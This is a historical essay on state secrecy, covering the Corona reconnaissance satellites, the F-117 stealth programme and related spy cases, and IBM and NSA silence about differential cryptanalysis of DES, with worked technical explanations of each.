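In March the Defense Department classified the details of every military space programme, including those that were not sensitive. According to the directive, which is described in *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976* (Richelson, 2007), an open policy for some launches would draw attention to the rest. From then on the Air Force announced launches without giving their purpose.

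Refusing to comment had a large advantage over the Discoverer cover story, because nobody can disprove a refusal. A false purpose has to fit what people can observe, and it becomes harder to believe with every launch. But the refusal has to cover harmless satellites as well. If the Air Force had explained its weather satellites and stayed silent about Corona, observers could have identified Corona from the silence.

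The officers still needed a cover story when something went wrong. In the spring of 1964 a Corona satellite repeatedly acknowledged the command to release its capsule but didn't release it. Shortly after midnight on 26 May, people in Maracaibo, Venezuela, saw burning objects in the sky. Six weeks later two farm workers near the Colombian border found a battered golden object. Their employer tried and failed to sell it, then pulled off parts to use as utensils and children's toys. On 1 August a local photographer telephoned the American embassy. Corona officers flew in, posing as ordinary Air Force men, bought the capsule from the Venezuelan government and dismissed it as a NASA experiment gone wrong. *The New York Times* ran about a dozen lines on it. But a newspaper in Venezuela printed three photographs showing the charred roll of film on its spool. Any Soviet intelligence officer who saw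 them could have confirmed how the system worked.

### What Moscow knew

Journalists came close to the truth before Discoverer was announced. In June 1958 the trade magazine *Aviation Week* published an article about an accelerated project to build a reconnaissance satellite. The article worried Richard Bissell, who ran Corona for the CIA, and he had it checked. A colleague told him that it combined a few facts with a good deal of speculation and obvious deduction. This was reassuring about leaks, but Soviet readers could make the same deductions.

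The best Soviet evidence is *American Military Technical Means of Combat in Space* (Vysotskiy, 1962), an article by an engineer general in a top-secret edition of the journal *Military Thought*. The edition went to press on 29 December 1961, and the CIA obtained and translated the article. It flatly describes the Discoverers as "experimental reconnaissance satellites" and explains that the film travelled in the nose, in a container with its own parachute. Moscow therefore knew the satellites' purpose and basic method within about three years of the December 1958 announcement, and perhaps much earlier.

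Vysotskiy counted 11 containers returned from orbit, which matches the number of recoveries in the CIA history up to that date. But he wrongly thought they had all brought back reconnaissance film. Discoverer XIII carried none, and on Discoverer XVII the film broke almost at once. He doesn't say where his information came from, but this looks more like the work of someone who had counted the announced recoveries than of someone with a source inside the programme.

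He also seems to have missed how important Discoverer was. He treated it as a test for Samos, the much-publicised Air Force satellite that had grown out of WS-117L, and he expected Samos to do the serious work of finding missile sites. In fact the first four successful Corona missions had already photographed nearly half the area the Americans cared about. Part of the cover had survived, because a senior Soviet officer knew that Discoverer was a spy satellite and still thought of it as an experiment. (He may not have known everything that Soviet intelligence knew.)

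### Working out how sharp the pictures were

The article gives no resolution for Corona, but it does for Samos, and the calculation isn't difficult. The smallest detail that a camera can record on the ground is roughly

altitude ÷ (focal length × lines per millimetre),

where the last figure is the number of separate lines that the lens and film can distinguish in a millimetre. Vysotskiy assumed an altitude of 240 kilometres, focal lengths from 30 to 360 centimetres, and 40 to 100 lines per millimetre. For the best combination, 240,000 metres divided by 3,600 × 100 gives about 0.7 metres. At the other extreme he put the limit at 18 metres.

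Corona's lens had a focal length of 61 centimetres. At 185 kilometres, with the film he assumed, the formula gives a resolution of between 3 and 7.6 metres. The first cameras had a resolution of about 12 metres. This improved to about 3 metres by 1963 and to as little as 1.5 metres in the last satellites. So a Soviet engineer who knew the focal length would have overestimated the early satellites and might have been about right a few years later.

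Without the focal length, he could only narrow the resolution to between less than a metre and 18 metres. An analyst can find an airfield at 18 metres and distinguish one aircraft from another at less than a metre. Soviet trackers could measure the altitude themselves, but not the focal length or the film quality, so those two were worth hiding. No published Soviet document shows that Moscow obtained them while Corona was flying, but we can't infer from a single 1961 article what Soviet intelligence learned over the next ten years.

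### Why neither side said anything

The two governments had already done this with the U-2. Moscow protested the flights privately but didn't tell its own public, because that would have meant admitting it couldn't stop them. Washington kept quiet because it was violating Soviet airspace.

In August 1960 an American intelligence estimate concluded that an open admission about satellites would compel the Soviets to react. A year earlier Richard Leghorn, head of the company that designed Corona's camera, had argued against secrecy because he thought it put the satellites in the worst possible light by making them look like espionage. The estimate's argument mostly prevailed, and the Americans had good reason to worry about a Soviet reaction. In December 1962 Charyk, who ran the National Reconnaissance Office, the secret agency that managed the satellites, told the director of the CIA that there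 was no really effective defence against some kinds of direct attack on them (Charyk, 1962, *Assessment of Possible Soviet Threats to Satellite Reconnaissance*).

So the secrecy probably served mainly to let the Soviets ignore what they knew. They would have learned little from an official announcement, but it would have made it harder for them to keep doing nothing.

At the United Nations in 1962, the Soviets proposed a declaration against gathering intelligence by satellite, but they dropped the demand the following year. By then they had a reason to want such satellites left alone. Their own, called Zenit, first brought back film in 1962. Zenit flew as part of Kosmos, a series the Soviet government described as scientific, which was a cover much like Discoverer. *U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance Program*, an American paper of 1962, records that both governments insisted that any reports to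 the UN on national space plans should be voluntary.

The Americans had some trouble working out what the Kosmos satellites were for. In July 1963 the CIA's director told the Secretary of State that the United States had been trying for some time to determine whether the Soviets were taking photographs from orbit. *In 1963, CIA Said It Had Copies of Soviet Spysat Images* (Aftergood, 2015) reports that the director also said the agency had "good reproductions" of Soviet satellite pictures. It is unclear how the agency got them. A year later Khrushchev himself was talking about reconnaissance satellites, and American officials were studying his remarks about using them to watch Cuba.

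Washington still said nothing publicly. Officials proposed showing the Soviets a Corona photograph, briefing NATO, or releasing mapping data, but security officers nearly always won the argument. The secrecy rules also hindered people who had to use the film. In January 1962 a Pentagon representative complained that the organisations that would interpret pictures from a new camera weren't allowed to know about it beforehand. He thought national security had already suffered for "a very questionable security requirement." In 1967 an official, probably at the CIA, suggested admitting to a resolution of three to ten feet and implying that the country needed nothing better. The admission would have been true, but it would have hidden the sharper satellites then coming into use.

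### What lasted until 1995

President Carter finally acknowledged in 1978 that the United States used satellites to check compliance with arms treaties, but he released none of the pictures. The government later treated its stealth aircraft similarly, admitting that it had them but not explaining them.

Corona's photographs stayed secret for another 17 years, although the last satellite had flown in 1972. *Declassification's Great Leap Forward* (Ruffner, 1996) describes how a task force decided in early 1994 that releasing them would do no harm. Other officials worried about admitting that the satellites had photographed friendly countries and the United States itself, and about having to answer requests for material on newer systems. Lawyers decided that only the President could approve the release, and Clinton approved it for more than 800,000 images on 22 February 1995. Plummer could then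 tell his family what he had been doing. Ingard Clausen, the first manager of the capsule project at General Electric, recalls in a book of reminiscences (Clausen and Miller, 2012) that his wife wanted a bomb shelter in 1960 and he had to refuse without saying why.

Corona gives a mixed result on the test for a surviving secret. The Soviet Union certainly wanted to know about the satellites and had the means to look. It always knew they existed, and by the end of 1961 it had learned their purpose and basic method. The declassified record shows no sign that Moscow got the exact resolution, the camera design or the photographs before the satellites retired. But there is little evidence from the Soviet side, which is the test's third condition, so we can say little more than that these details were probably kept secret.

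It is also unclear how much the secrecy contributed to Corona's success. Its operators feared that if the Soviets knew about the cameras, they would build dummies to fool them. The Soviets did know, but the satellites still found all of their missile complexes. (The CIA history reports no successful dummies, though one that worked wouldn't appear in it.) Germany could have made Ultra useless by changing its ciphers, but the Soviet Union couldn't move a missile base every time a satellite came over, so the Americans could keep using Corona after the main secret was out. By 1968 they were confident enough in its coverage to state outright in an intelligence report that the Soviets had started no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year.

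### Boyce, Lee and Kampiles

Later American satellites lost much more of their secrecy, through ordinary theft. Christopher Boyce, a young clerk at the California contractor TRW, had access to a vault of secret communications. From 1975 he and a childhood friend, Andrew Daulton Lee, sold documents to the Soviet embassy in Mexico City, including material on Rhyolite, a satellite that intercepted signals from Soviet missile tests. The police caught both men in January 1977.

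In 1978 William Kampiles, a former junior CIA officer, sold a Soviet agent in Athens the manual for the KH-11 satellite for about 3,000 dollars. The KH-11 had been in orbit for little more than a year. It sent its pictures down by radio rather than in capsules, and the Soviets reportedly hadn't realised that it took photographs at all. If so, the United States had hidden its purpose better than it ever hid Corona's. The CIA learned of the sale only after Kampiles told a former colleague about his dealings with the Soviets. It then found that it couldn't account for about a dozen other copies of the manual.

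Both leaks came from people whose minor jobs gave them legitimate access. They didn't need to understand how the satellites worked, since they could hand over documents written by people who did. A jury convicted Kampiles in November 1978, but the Soviets already had the manual.

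## Keeping the details after the existence is known: stealth aircraft

In August 1980 Harold Brown, the American Secretary of Defense, announced that the United States had learned to build aircraft that radar could hardly detect. Newspapers had already reported this, and he said confirming it would make the details easier to protect. Lockheed had been test-flying such an aircraft since 1977. It was also building a larger one, the F-117, which Brown did not mention and which the Pentagon kept hidden for another eight years. Outsiders could not look at it closely until April 1990, more than six years after it entered service.

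### Shape, coatings and the fourth root

A radar sends out radio waves and picks up whatever bounces back. Engineers describe the strength of the echo by a radar cross section, the size of an imaginary target that would return the same echo while scattering the waves evenly in every direction. For a flat metal plate that squarely faces the radar, it is

4π × area² ÷ wavelength².

At a wavelength of three centimetres, a flat plate of one square metre facing the radar has a radar cross-section of about 14,000 square metres. This is so large because the plate acts as a mirror and returns nearly all the waves in a beam a degree or two wide. If the plate is tilted by 30 degrees, the beam misses the radar and only a weak echo returns, mostly from the edges.

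An ordinary aircraft has a rounded body, so some part of it always faces the radar. Its corners, such as those between the tail and the body, also send radar waves straight back to the radar. Lockheed built the F-117 from flat panels at odd angles, so that from most directions none of them faces the radar. *The Black Jet* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1990) describes how the designers also hid the engine blades, which reflect strongly, behind screens. They covered the skin with a material that absorbs some of the remaining waves and turns their energy into heat.

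A large cut in an aircraft's radar echo produces a much smaller cut in the range at which radar can detect it. The waves spread out on the way to the aircraft and again on the way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, and the detection range depends on the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross section. Lockheed had already cut the cross section of its A-12 and SR-71 spy planes a hundredfold, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth* (1992). That would reduce a detection range of 200 kilometres to about 63. A ten-thousandfold cut would reduce it to 20 kilometres, which the F-117 covers in little more than a minute at its top speed of 646 miles per hour. Radar can still detect the aircraft at that range, but defenders have little time to find it, track it and fire a missile.

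### A Soviet book

Once the panels reflect radar waves away from the receiver, the echoes from their edges matter much more, and these are hard to calculate. Waves that strike an edge create extra electric currents there, which send out weak waves in many directions. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist in Moscow, worked out how to calculate this effect and published the method openly. Richelson (2013) dates the work to 1962, while The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth* gives 1966. The Soviet air force neither classified nor used the work, and the US Air Force translated it in 1971.

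Denys Overholser, a radar specialist at Lockheed, saw that the method let an engineer calculate the reflection from a surface and the contribution of its edges separately, then add the two. Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's Skunk Works division, called this "the Rosetta Stone breakthrough for stealth technology." Lockheed's computer program Echo 1 predicted the radar echo from a design. It could calculate in only two dimensions, which is why the aircraft had flat facets instead of smooth curves. When Rich demonstrated an early model to a visiting officer, the radar screen stayed empty until a crow landed on the model.

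The Soviets had the theory first, and in their own language, so the American secret was that somebody had used it to design an aircraft that worked. In 1984 CIA analysts wrote that they felt certain the Soviets had had no stealth programme in the 1970s. Such certainty about an adversary is risky, but no Soviet stealth aircraft from those years has ever turned up. The Soviets had a decade or more to make the discovery independently and apparently didn't. They may have thought the idea hopeless, as some very good American engineers did. When Kelly Johnson, Rich's predecessor and the designer of the U-2, saw the first stealth aircraft, he kicked Rich and told him it would never fly.

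Secrecy also nearly kept Lockheed out of the project. In 1974 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked five aircraft companies how small an aircraft's radar echo had to be to escape detection, and whether they could build one with an echo that small. It left out Lockheed because it didn't know about the company's work on the A-12 for the CIA. Johnson had to get a letter from the CIA before he could describe that work. DARPA then let Lockheed join on a one-dollar contract, according to the agency's *Stealth*.

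### What each announcement gave away

The first stealth demonstrator, Have Blue, flew in 1977 and was about 40 percent smaller than the F-117. Lockheed got the contract to develop the F-117 on 16 November 1978. The government officially admitted nothing about stealth aircraft until 1980.

The Soviets learned from Brown's announcement that the idea worked, which may have been the most useful thing they could learn, since they already had Ufimtsev's book. The CIA thought in 1984 that the Soviets had probably stepped up their research in the early 1980s because the Americans were so interested. The agency did not single out the announcement, and earlier newspaper stories might have had the same effect. Republicans accused Brown of giving away a secret to help President Carter, who had cancelled the B-1 bomber and was running for re-election.

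The public argument then turned to a future stealth bomber. A Congressional Research Service (1981) brief dated 17 June listed it among the candidates to replace the B-52. The F-117 made its first flight the next day, without any announcement. By 1985, a newspaper reporting on an espionage case explained that stealth aircraft used specially shaped surfaces and radar-absorbing coatings (*Engineer Enters Guilty Plea to Two Counts of Espionage*). The general method was therefore public, but an engineer trying to copy or defeat the F-117 still did not know its shape, its materials or the size of its radar echo.

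In November 1988 the Pentagon admitted that the F-117 existed and released one blurred photograph. It did not show the aircraft's shape clearly until 21 April 1990, when two pilots landed F-117s in front of a crowd at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Officials also gave the cost and the number built, but they wouldn't discuss the weapons. The reporter from Air & Space Forces Magazine couldn't tell whether a bump on top of the canopy was a periscope or a lamp.

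### Night work at Tonopah

The F-117 was a special access programme. Each such programme has its own list of approved people, and nobody else may see its material, whatever their clearance. Officials may deny that some of these programmes exist, and may brief only a few members of Congress on them.

Lockheed's workforce on the project grew from about 75 to a few thousand, and each clearance took several months. People waiting for clearance worked in a large shop called "the icebox", on parts that did not reveal the project. About 500 suppliers contributed. Lockheed took the engines from the F/A-18, the flight-control computers from the F-16 and the navigation system from the B-52 to save time and reduce technical risk. Reusing these parts probably also let many suppliers fill orders without learning much about the aircraft.

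Lockheed tested the F-117 at Area 51, a remote site in Nevada. In 1962, CIA officers had considered photographing the site with a Corona satellite to find out what the Soviets might learn from their own satellites. The operational squadrons were at Tonopah, 160 miles north of Las Vegas. Each new aircraft arrived there at night inside a C-5 transport. For eight years, the pilots and mechanics who lived near Nellis left their families each week on a chartered airliner and came back four days later, without telling anyone where they had been. Work often didn't begin until an hour after sunset. The unit also flew the A-7, an old type of attack jet, as cover.

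The programme cost $6.56 billion over twelve years, or about $550 million a year. That was roughly 0.2 percent of the American defence budget in the mid-1980s. Officials listed the programme only in classified budget documents, under the name Senior Trend. A project as expensive as the atomic bomb would have been much harder to hide in the budget.

Journalists knew that a stealth fighter existed but guessed wrong about what it looked like. They usually called it the F-19, because the Air Force had apparently skipped that number, and in 1986 the Testor company sold a plastic kit of a smooth, rounded F-19 that looked nothing like the real aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) passed on a report that the Pentagon and the CIA were spreading disinformation about 15 to 20 projects, including the stealth fighter. It isn't clear that either was responsible for the wrong drawings, which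 may have been mistaken guesses.

The mistake also got into secret documents. In August 1985 American intelligence agencies produced an estimate of how the Soviets would react to stealth. One of its figures, marked Top Secret, came from *Aviation Week* and was based on speculation about the fighter's shape. Richelson suggests that the Air Force may have withheld the real shape from American intelligence analysts.

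Soviet analysts were reading the same press. The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter* describes a 1988 CIA memo which found that one journalist, Bill Sweetman, accounted for 40 percent of the references to Western press reports in Soviet writing on stealth. The memo concluded that the Soviets "likely have a good understanding" of the American programmes and might already have a prototype. If they had the shape wrong, though, their understanding had a major gap. The Russians did not fly a stealth fighter until 2010, although the Soviet collapse explains part of that delay. The CIA based its estimate on published articles, which are weak evidence of what Soviet spies or radar engineers knew.

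### What the secrecy cost

Two pilots died in F-117 crashes, in July 1986 and October 1987, after becoming disoriented in the dark. The aircraft had only one seat, so a pilot's first flight in it was solo, and until 1988 secrecy required that flight to take place at night. The wing commander said afterwards that it was a lot easier "if you can see outside." The F-117 was designed for night attacks, so its pilots would have had to fly in the dark anyway, and three losses in nine years was a good record by Air Force standards.

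Secrecy also kept the aircraft out of combat. The Air Force nearly sent F-117s to bomb Libya in April 1986, but Caspar Weinberger, then Secretary of Defense, was reluctant to reveal them. One of the F-111s that went instead was lost with its crew of two. Commanders had been able to use Ultra without exposing it if they first sent a reconnaissance aircraft, but they could not be sure of recovering every piece of an F-117 that crashed in a defended city. The F-117 first saw combat in Panama in December 1989, after the Pentagon had acknowledged its existence.

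Full-scale development cost 53 percent more than planned. The Air Force blamed delays in security clearances, but also inflation, a shortage of workers and slow deliveries of materials, so it's hard to say how much of the overrun was due to secrecy. Officers had presented the programme as a model of efficiency in 1988, and the public learned of these problems only a few years later. In Panama one bomb missed its target by 325 yards, yet officials in Washington heard of "direct hits". The Pentagon claimed that the F-117 had a hit rate of 80 percent in the 1991 Gulf War, but auditors later put it at between 41 and 60 percent.

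Alan Brown, Lockheed's first programme manager for the aircraft, found it "delightful" that only six officers monitored his work, and the aircraft flew 31 months after the go-ahead. The Defense Science Board had argued in 1970 that secrecy slows down the country that practises it. Here it seems to have both slowed the work and sped it up, because Lockheed had to wait for clearances but not for committees. But one successful programme is a poor guide to what happens without much oversight. The Navy developed a stealth attack aircraft under similar secrecy, and it went so badly that the Defense Secretary cancelled it in January 1991.

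### Three engineers

The Soviets were trying to acquire stealth technology. In July 1981, Newsweek's *Poland's Man in Playa Del Ray* reported that they had made the bomber their next major target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* reports that they were spending $1.4 billion a year on stealing Western technology.

William Bell, a radar engineer at Hughes Aircraft in California, was short of money. His neighbour Marian Zacharski, who ran a Polish machinery company and shared his interest in sport, was a Polish intelligence officer. Bell first showed him one classified document to prove his credentials, then photographed more than 20 reports and handed over the film in the United States, Switzerland and Austria. The CIA put his pay at $110,000 over three years, while DHRA, a Pentagon personnel agency, puts it at more than $150,000. After the FBI confronted him in June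 1981, Bell confessed and helped catch Zacharski, who received a life sentence but went home in a prisoner exchange four years later.

The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) reprints the CIA's list of what Bell sold, which includes a "quiet radar" for the B-1 and stealth bombers. A stealth bomber's own radar signals can reveal it, and a quiet radar makes that less likely. This was a real loss, but the list contains nothing about the shape or coatings of stealth aircraft, and the F-117 apparently had no radar. The CIA said Bell's reports would save Poland and the Soviet Union hundreds of millions of dollars in research. That figure covered everything he sold, including reports on several missiles and a sonar. Weinberger distributed the CIA's report while campaigning for tighter security.

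Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at Northrop, which was building the stealth bomber, did try to sell stealth technology itself. He contacted Soviet diplomats in late 1984, but the two buyers who met him were FBI agents. According to the FBI's *The Spy Who Struck Out* (2004), he brought manuals and blueprints that he had smuggled out under his coat, and the agents arrested him on 18 December after paying him $25,000. He received a life sentence. The Soviets are not known to have got anything from him, but the guards at the plant had failed to stop him from taking the documents, and the FBI caught him only because it learned of his approach to the Soviets.

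Noshir Gowadia worked at Northrop from 1968 to 1986, partly on the B-2 bomber's propulsion system. Between 2003 and 2005 he made six trips to China, according to Courthouse News, and helped design an exhaust nozzle that would make a Chinese cruise missile harder to detect by its heat. A jury in Hawaii convicted him in August 2010. It also found that he had disclosed the range at which infrared missiles could lock on to the B-2. He received at least $110,000, though AFOSI, the Air Force's investigation service, says he received about $2 million. A prosecutor told reporters, "We litigated know-how" (Taipei Times, 2010). Gowadia had left Northrop 17 years before his first trip, and he mainly sold his ability to do the work.

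### The wreck in Serbia

On 27 March 1999, three nights after F-117s took part in the first strikes of the Kosovo war, a Serbian crew shot one down west of Belgrade with a missile of 1960s design. The crew's commander later gave much of the credit to an old radar with a wavelength of about two metres. The F-117's shape hides it less well at such wavelengths, because they are similar in size to parts of the aircraft. The F-117s had also been flying similar routes night after night.

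The Serbs put pieces of the wreck in a museum. A retired Croatian admiral said in 2011 that Chinese agents had bought other pieces from local farmers, and many people assume that Russia got some too. The F-117's shape had been public for nine years, so the wreckage was mainly useful for its materials. A laboratory could measure the coating's thickness, identify its ingredients, and study the joints, the exhaust and the fine screens over the sensors. It would have been much harder to learn how Lockheed applied the coating consistently, or how to calculate the radar echo of a different design. The F-117's design was also more than twenty years old by the time of the crash, and newer stealth aircraft had curved surfaces.

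### Whether stolen designs are enough

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that a country that is behind in weapons can no longer catch up cheaply by copying, as it once could and as many scholars of international relations have assumed it can. Weapons have become so complex, they argue, that imitation no longer saves time or money. Much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, and in War on the Rocks they quote a former defence secretary, Ashton Carter, and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. China has had far better access to foreign designs but has struggled to build fighters that rival the American ones.

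The F-117's development gives this argument some support. Lockheed spent about three years designing the four air-data probes on the aircraft's nose to keep their radar echo small, because their tips could not be coated. Engineers first tried to cover the sensor openings with sheets of gallium arsenide, which cost $500,000 each. After a technician broke one, they switched to a steel mesh fine enough to block radar waves but coarse enough to let infrared through. A thief with the drawings could copy the mesh quickly, but he wouldn't know which of the thousands of other dimensions mattered, or how a small manufacturing error in one would affect the echo.

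Gowadia's case is a problem for Carter's maxim because, even if a spy can't photograph skill, a government can hire the person who has it. But one engineer can't bring a whole industry's skills with him, and the Chinese wanted Gowadia's help with a nozzle, which is only one part of an aircraft.

Critics have also disputed the comparison with battleships. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) points out that *Dreadnought* mostly combined existing technologies in a new way, while stealth required new research. Guided weapons would be a fairer modern comparison, and China seems to have mastered those better than stealth. If so, the difficulty of copying depends on the kind of weapon and may not have risen for every kind. Robert Farley also objects that China trails only the United States in stealth. Gilli and Gilli answer in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military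 Technology* (2019) that stealth has spread remarkably slowly, given that the underlying physics dates from the nineteenth century.

Stealth technology spread slowly. China's first stealth fighter flew in 2011 and entered service in 2018, 35 years after the F-117. But the Soviet Union collapsed during that period, and China seems to have started serious work only in the late 1990s, so we can't attribute the whole delay to the difficulty of copying, let alone to secrecy. China has since built the aircraft in large numbers. The argument about the difficulty of copying also applies only to things a thief has to build, which may exclude model weights.

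A rival may not need to match the original, either. Testimony published by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission described Chinese weapons as generally worse than the best Western ones but good enough for many buyers, thanks to investment and "a healthy dose of espionage". To shoot down a stealth aircraft, as the Serbs did without being able to build one, a country needs to know where the aircraft's radar echo is strongest and when it will fly over.

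## Secret knowledge that others can discover: cryptography at IBM, NSA and GCHQ

A country that got hold of the F-117's drawings would still have needed years to learn how to build it. A mathematical method has much less of this protection, because a competent mathematician who learns it or thinks of it can use it with paper and a computer. In the 1970s, cryptographers at IBM, the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, kept quiet about two such methods. One was differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking ciphers. The other was public-key cryptography, which lets people send each other secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Outsiders independently discovered and published both before the insiders admitted to having known them.

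IBM's team came across differential cryptanalysis while designing a cipher for cash machines. The US government adopted the cipher in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) for sensitive but unclassified data, and banks relied on it for more than twenty years. Coppersmith (1994), who had helped defend the cipher against differential cryptanalysis, finally explained the method and the defence in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*.

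### How the key cancels out

DES encrypts a message in 64-bit blocks under a 56-bit key. It splits each block into two halves and mixes them in 16 rounds. Each round combines one half with bits of the key, passes the result through eight small tables called S-boxes, rearranges the output, and combines that with the other half. Bits are combined by exclusive or, written ⊕, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Each S-box is fixed and public, and turns six bits into four.

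Someone who has a message and its enciphered version can't trace one to the other, because unknown key bits enter at every S-box. Differential cryptanalysis gets round this by following two messages at once and looking only at the difference between them. If a and b are the message bits on their way to the same S-box, and k the key bits, then the S-box receives a ⊕ k and b ⊕ k. The difference between these is

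(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b,

because k ⊕ k is always zero. Take the message bits 011010 and 101110, which differ by 110100. If the key bits happen to be 110011, the S-box receives 101001 and 011101, which also differ by 110100. Any other key would give the same difference.

The S-box then changes the difference, and some output differences are more likely than others. Its 64 possible inputs form 32 pairs with any given difference. If all 16 possible output differences were equally likely, each would come from two of those pairs. In Coppersmith's example, the input difference 110100 leads to only eight output differences, and one of them, 0010, comes from 8 of the 32 pairs. An attacker who guesses 0010 will be right a quarter of the time without knowing anything about the key.

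A correct bet narrows down the key. The eight pairs contain 16 of the 64 possible inputs, so if he knows the message bits, only 16 of the 64 possible values of the six key bits could have produced one of those inputs. A correct bet on another pair of messages leaves a different set of 16, and the true value must be in both. Wrong bets produce more or less random sets of values, so once he has enough pairs, the true value appears more often than any other.

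But the attacker sees only what enters the first round and what leaves the last, so he has to predict the differences in between. The chance that a whole chain of predictions is right is roughly the product of the separate chances. In the best chain against DES, three neighbouring S-boxes receive different inputs from the two messages but give identical outputs. The chances of this are 7/32, 4/32 and 5/32 for the three boxes, which multiply to 35/8192, or about one in 234. In the next round, the half that enters the S-boxes is the same for both messages, so the attacker's prediction is certain to be right. The pattern then repeats.

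In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993), Biham and Shamir, the Israeli cryptographers who rediscovered the method, found a way to do without predictions at the beginning and end. The chain then has to hold for only twelve rounds, six of which are certain to hold. The other six each hold with probability 35/8192, so the whole chain holds about once in 160 trillion tries. The attack needs about that many messages, slightly more than 2⁴⁷.

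The differential attack needs chosen plaintexts, which are messages that the attacker picks and has enciphered by a machine holding the secret key. Alan Konheim, who managed the mathematicians at IBM Research who worked on the cipher, writes in *The Impetus to Creativity in Technology* that IBM's DES chip took 16 microseconds per block, so it would have needed about 80 years to encipher all the plaintexts. Trying every key takes up to 2⁵⁶ attempts, or about 72 quadrillion, but an attacker can spread them across as many of his own machines as he can afford. Coppersmith therefore considered the differential attack infeasible, even though it needs fewer plaintexts than there are keys to try.

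### The rules behind the tables

The team had to keep any such chain unlikely. One rule was that no more than 8 of the 32 pairs with a given input difference could produce the same output difference. Coppersmith's example is at that limit. Another rule was that changing a single input bit had to change at least two output bits. The wiring between rounds sent the four output bits of each S-box to six different S-boxes in the next round, with some bits going to two.

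Together these rules cause a small difference to spread. Except for the pattern with three neighbouring S-boxes, any chain must involve an average of at least 1.6 S-boxes per round. Over twelve rounds, an attacker would have to guess right about 19 times, with at most a one-in-four chance each time.

The three-box pattern gave an attacker the best chance, so the designers wrote a separate rule to make it as unlikely as they could. If all three S-boxes had been at the general limit of 8 in 32, each round that didn't succeed automatically would have succeeded once in 64 tries, and the attack would have needed 2³⁶ messages, about 69 billion. With the actual tables, it needed about 2,400 times as many.

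Coppersmith had helped design DES and wanted to dispel suspicions about it, so he was not a neutral witness. But the government had published the tables in March 1975, and anyone can check them against his rules. The tables also roughly confirm his dates, because a team that did not know about the attack would have been very unlikely to produce tables that resist it so well.

### An agreement with the NSA

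Levy's *Crypto* (2001) describes the agreement largely from the viewpoint of Walter Tuchman, the engineer who led the project at IBM's Kingston division. Early in 1974 Tuchman's boss sent him to the NSA. IBM needed an export licence to sell the chip abroad, and the agency wanted to control how the company developed and sold it. In return, the NSA offered to have its codebreakers test the cipher.

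Tuchman badly wanted this. IBM had been relying on its own mathematicians and on consultants such as James Simons, who had worked for an NSA contractor in Princeton. In 1973, Simons and three IBM researchers spent about seven weeks trying to break an earlier cipher called Lucifer, without success. He reported that two high school students probably wouldn't break it for a science fair, but that professionals might. Biham and Shamir later used differential cryptanalysis against versions of Lucifer with fewer rounds. If the NSA already knew about differential cryptanalysis in 1973, either nobody had told Simons or he wasn't free to tell IBM.

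The agreement tried to keep the agency's knowledge away from IBM. IBM's people would present their work while the NSA's people listened, and the rules forbade them to discuss it. Afterwards the agency would decide whether IBM had stumbled on anything sensitive. In 1974, by Levy's account, it had. Researchers at IBM's laboratory in Yorktown Heights had found what they called the "T attack", and IBM had redesigned the S-boxes to stop it. The NSA apparently knew the attack well and treated it as highly classified. It had IBM number the documents and lock them in safes. (This must have told IBM that the attack was important, which the rule of silence was supposed to avoid.)

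Coppersmith's version is much more guarded. He says that IBM's team knew the method by 1974 and that "after discussions with NSA, it was decided" not to publish the design reasons, because they would reveal the method and weaken the American lead in cryptography. He doesn't say who decided this, whether IBM found the method without help, or whether the NSA already had it, although his reference to an American lead makes more sense if the NSA did. Konheim supports Levy on who wanted secrecy, citing an email in which Tuchman said he believed the NSA wanted the design criteria, and the T attack in particular, kept secret. But Levy also relied on Tuchman, so both accounts may rest on Tuchman's memory alone.

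A public remark by Tuchman complicates the question of who knew first. According to *Data Encryption Standard*, a short history by NIST, the agency that issued the standard, he told a workshop that he had changed the S-boxes to meet a security requirement he hadn't known about before. NIST reports this just after explaining that the NSA had recommended that IBM make changes. Tuchman could have learned of the requirement from his colleagues in Yorktown Heights, which would fit Levy's account. If he learned of it from the NSA, the agency disclosed more than its own rules allowed.

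The government had also used patent law. Konheim dates a secrecy order on IBM's cipher patent to 17 October 1973 and its withdrawal to 14 November, whereas Levy cites an IBM memo about such an order from April 1974. They name different patents, so there may have been two orders. Breaching an order could bring a fine of $10,000 and two years in prison, and even the existence of the order Levy describes was secret. Konheim thought the 1973 order ludicrous because the idea was already public.

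This secrecy made people distrust IBM and the government, which had published the cipher but wouldn't explain the tables at its centre. Martin Hellman of Stanford and others suspected that the NSA had built in a trap door, a hidden weakness that would let it read everyone's messages. The suspicion was reasonable, since the CIA secretly part-owned the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG at the time. But the tables turned out to have been designed to make the cipher stronger. DES eventually became insecure because its key was too short, which critics had complained about from the start. In 1998 campaigners built a machine for about $130,000 that could find a key in an average of four and a half days.

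### Rediscovery

The outsiders who found differential cryptanalysis began with a cipher weaker than DES. In 1987 designers at the Japanese telephone company NTT published FEAL, which they meant to run faster than DES in software. It originally had only four rounds. Bert den Boer broke it in 1988 by comparing the encryptions of between 100 and 10,000 related messages. Coppersmith recognised some of the ideas of differential cryptanalysis in this attack. Two years later Sean Murphy needed only 20 chosen messages, and he published the method he had used.

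Biham and Shamir had been working on the same idea since 1988. At a conference in 1989, Shamir showed that he could break a version of DES with eight rounds but didn't explain how, so for a short time the outsiders also kept the method secret. They then published it in a series of papers. It broke eight-round DES in two minutes on a personal computer and also worked against several other ciphers and against hash functions, which reduce long messages to short fingerprints.

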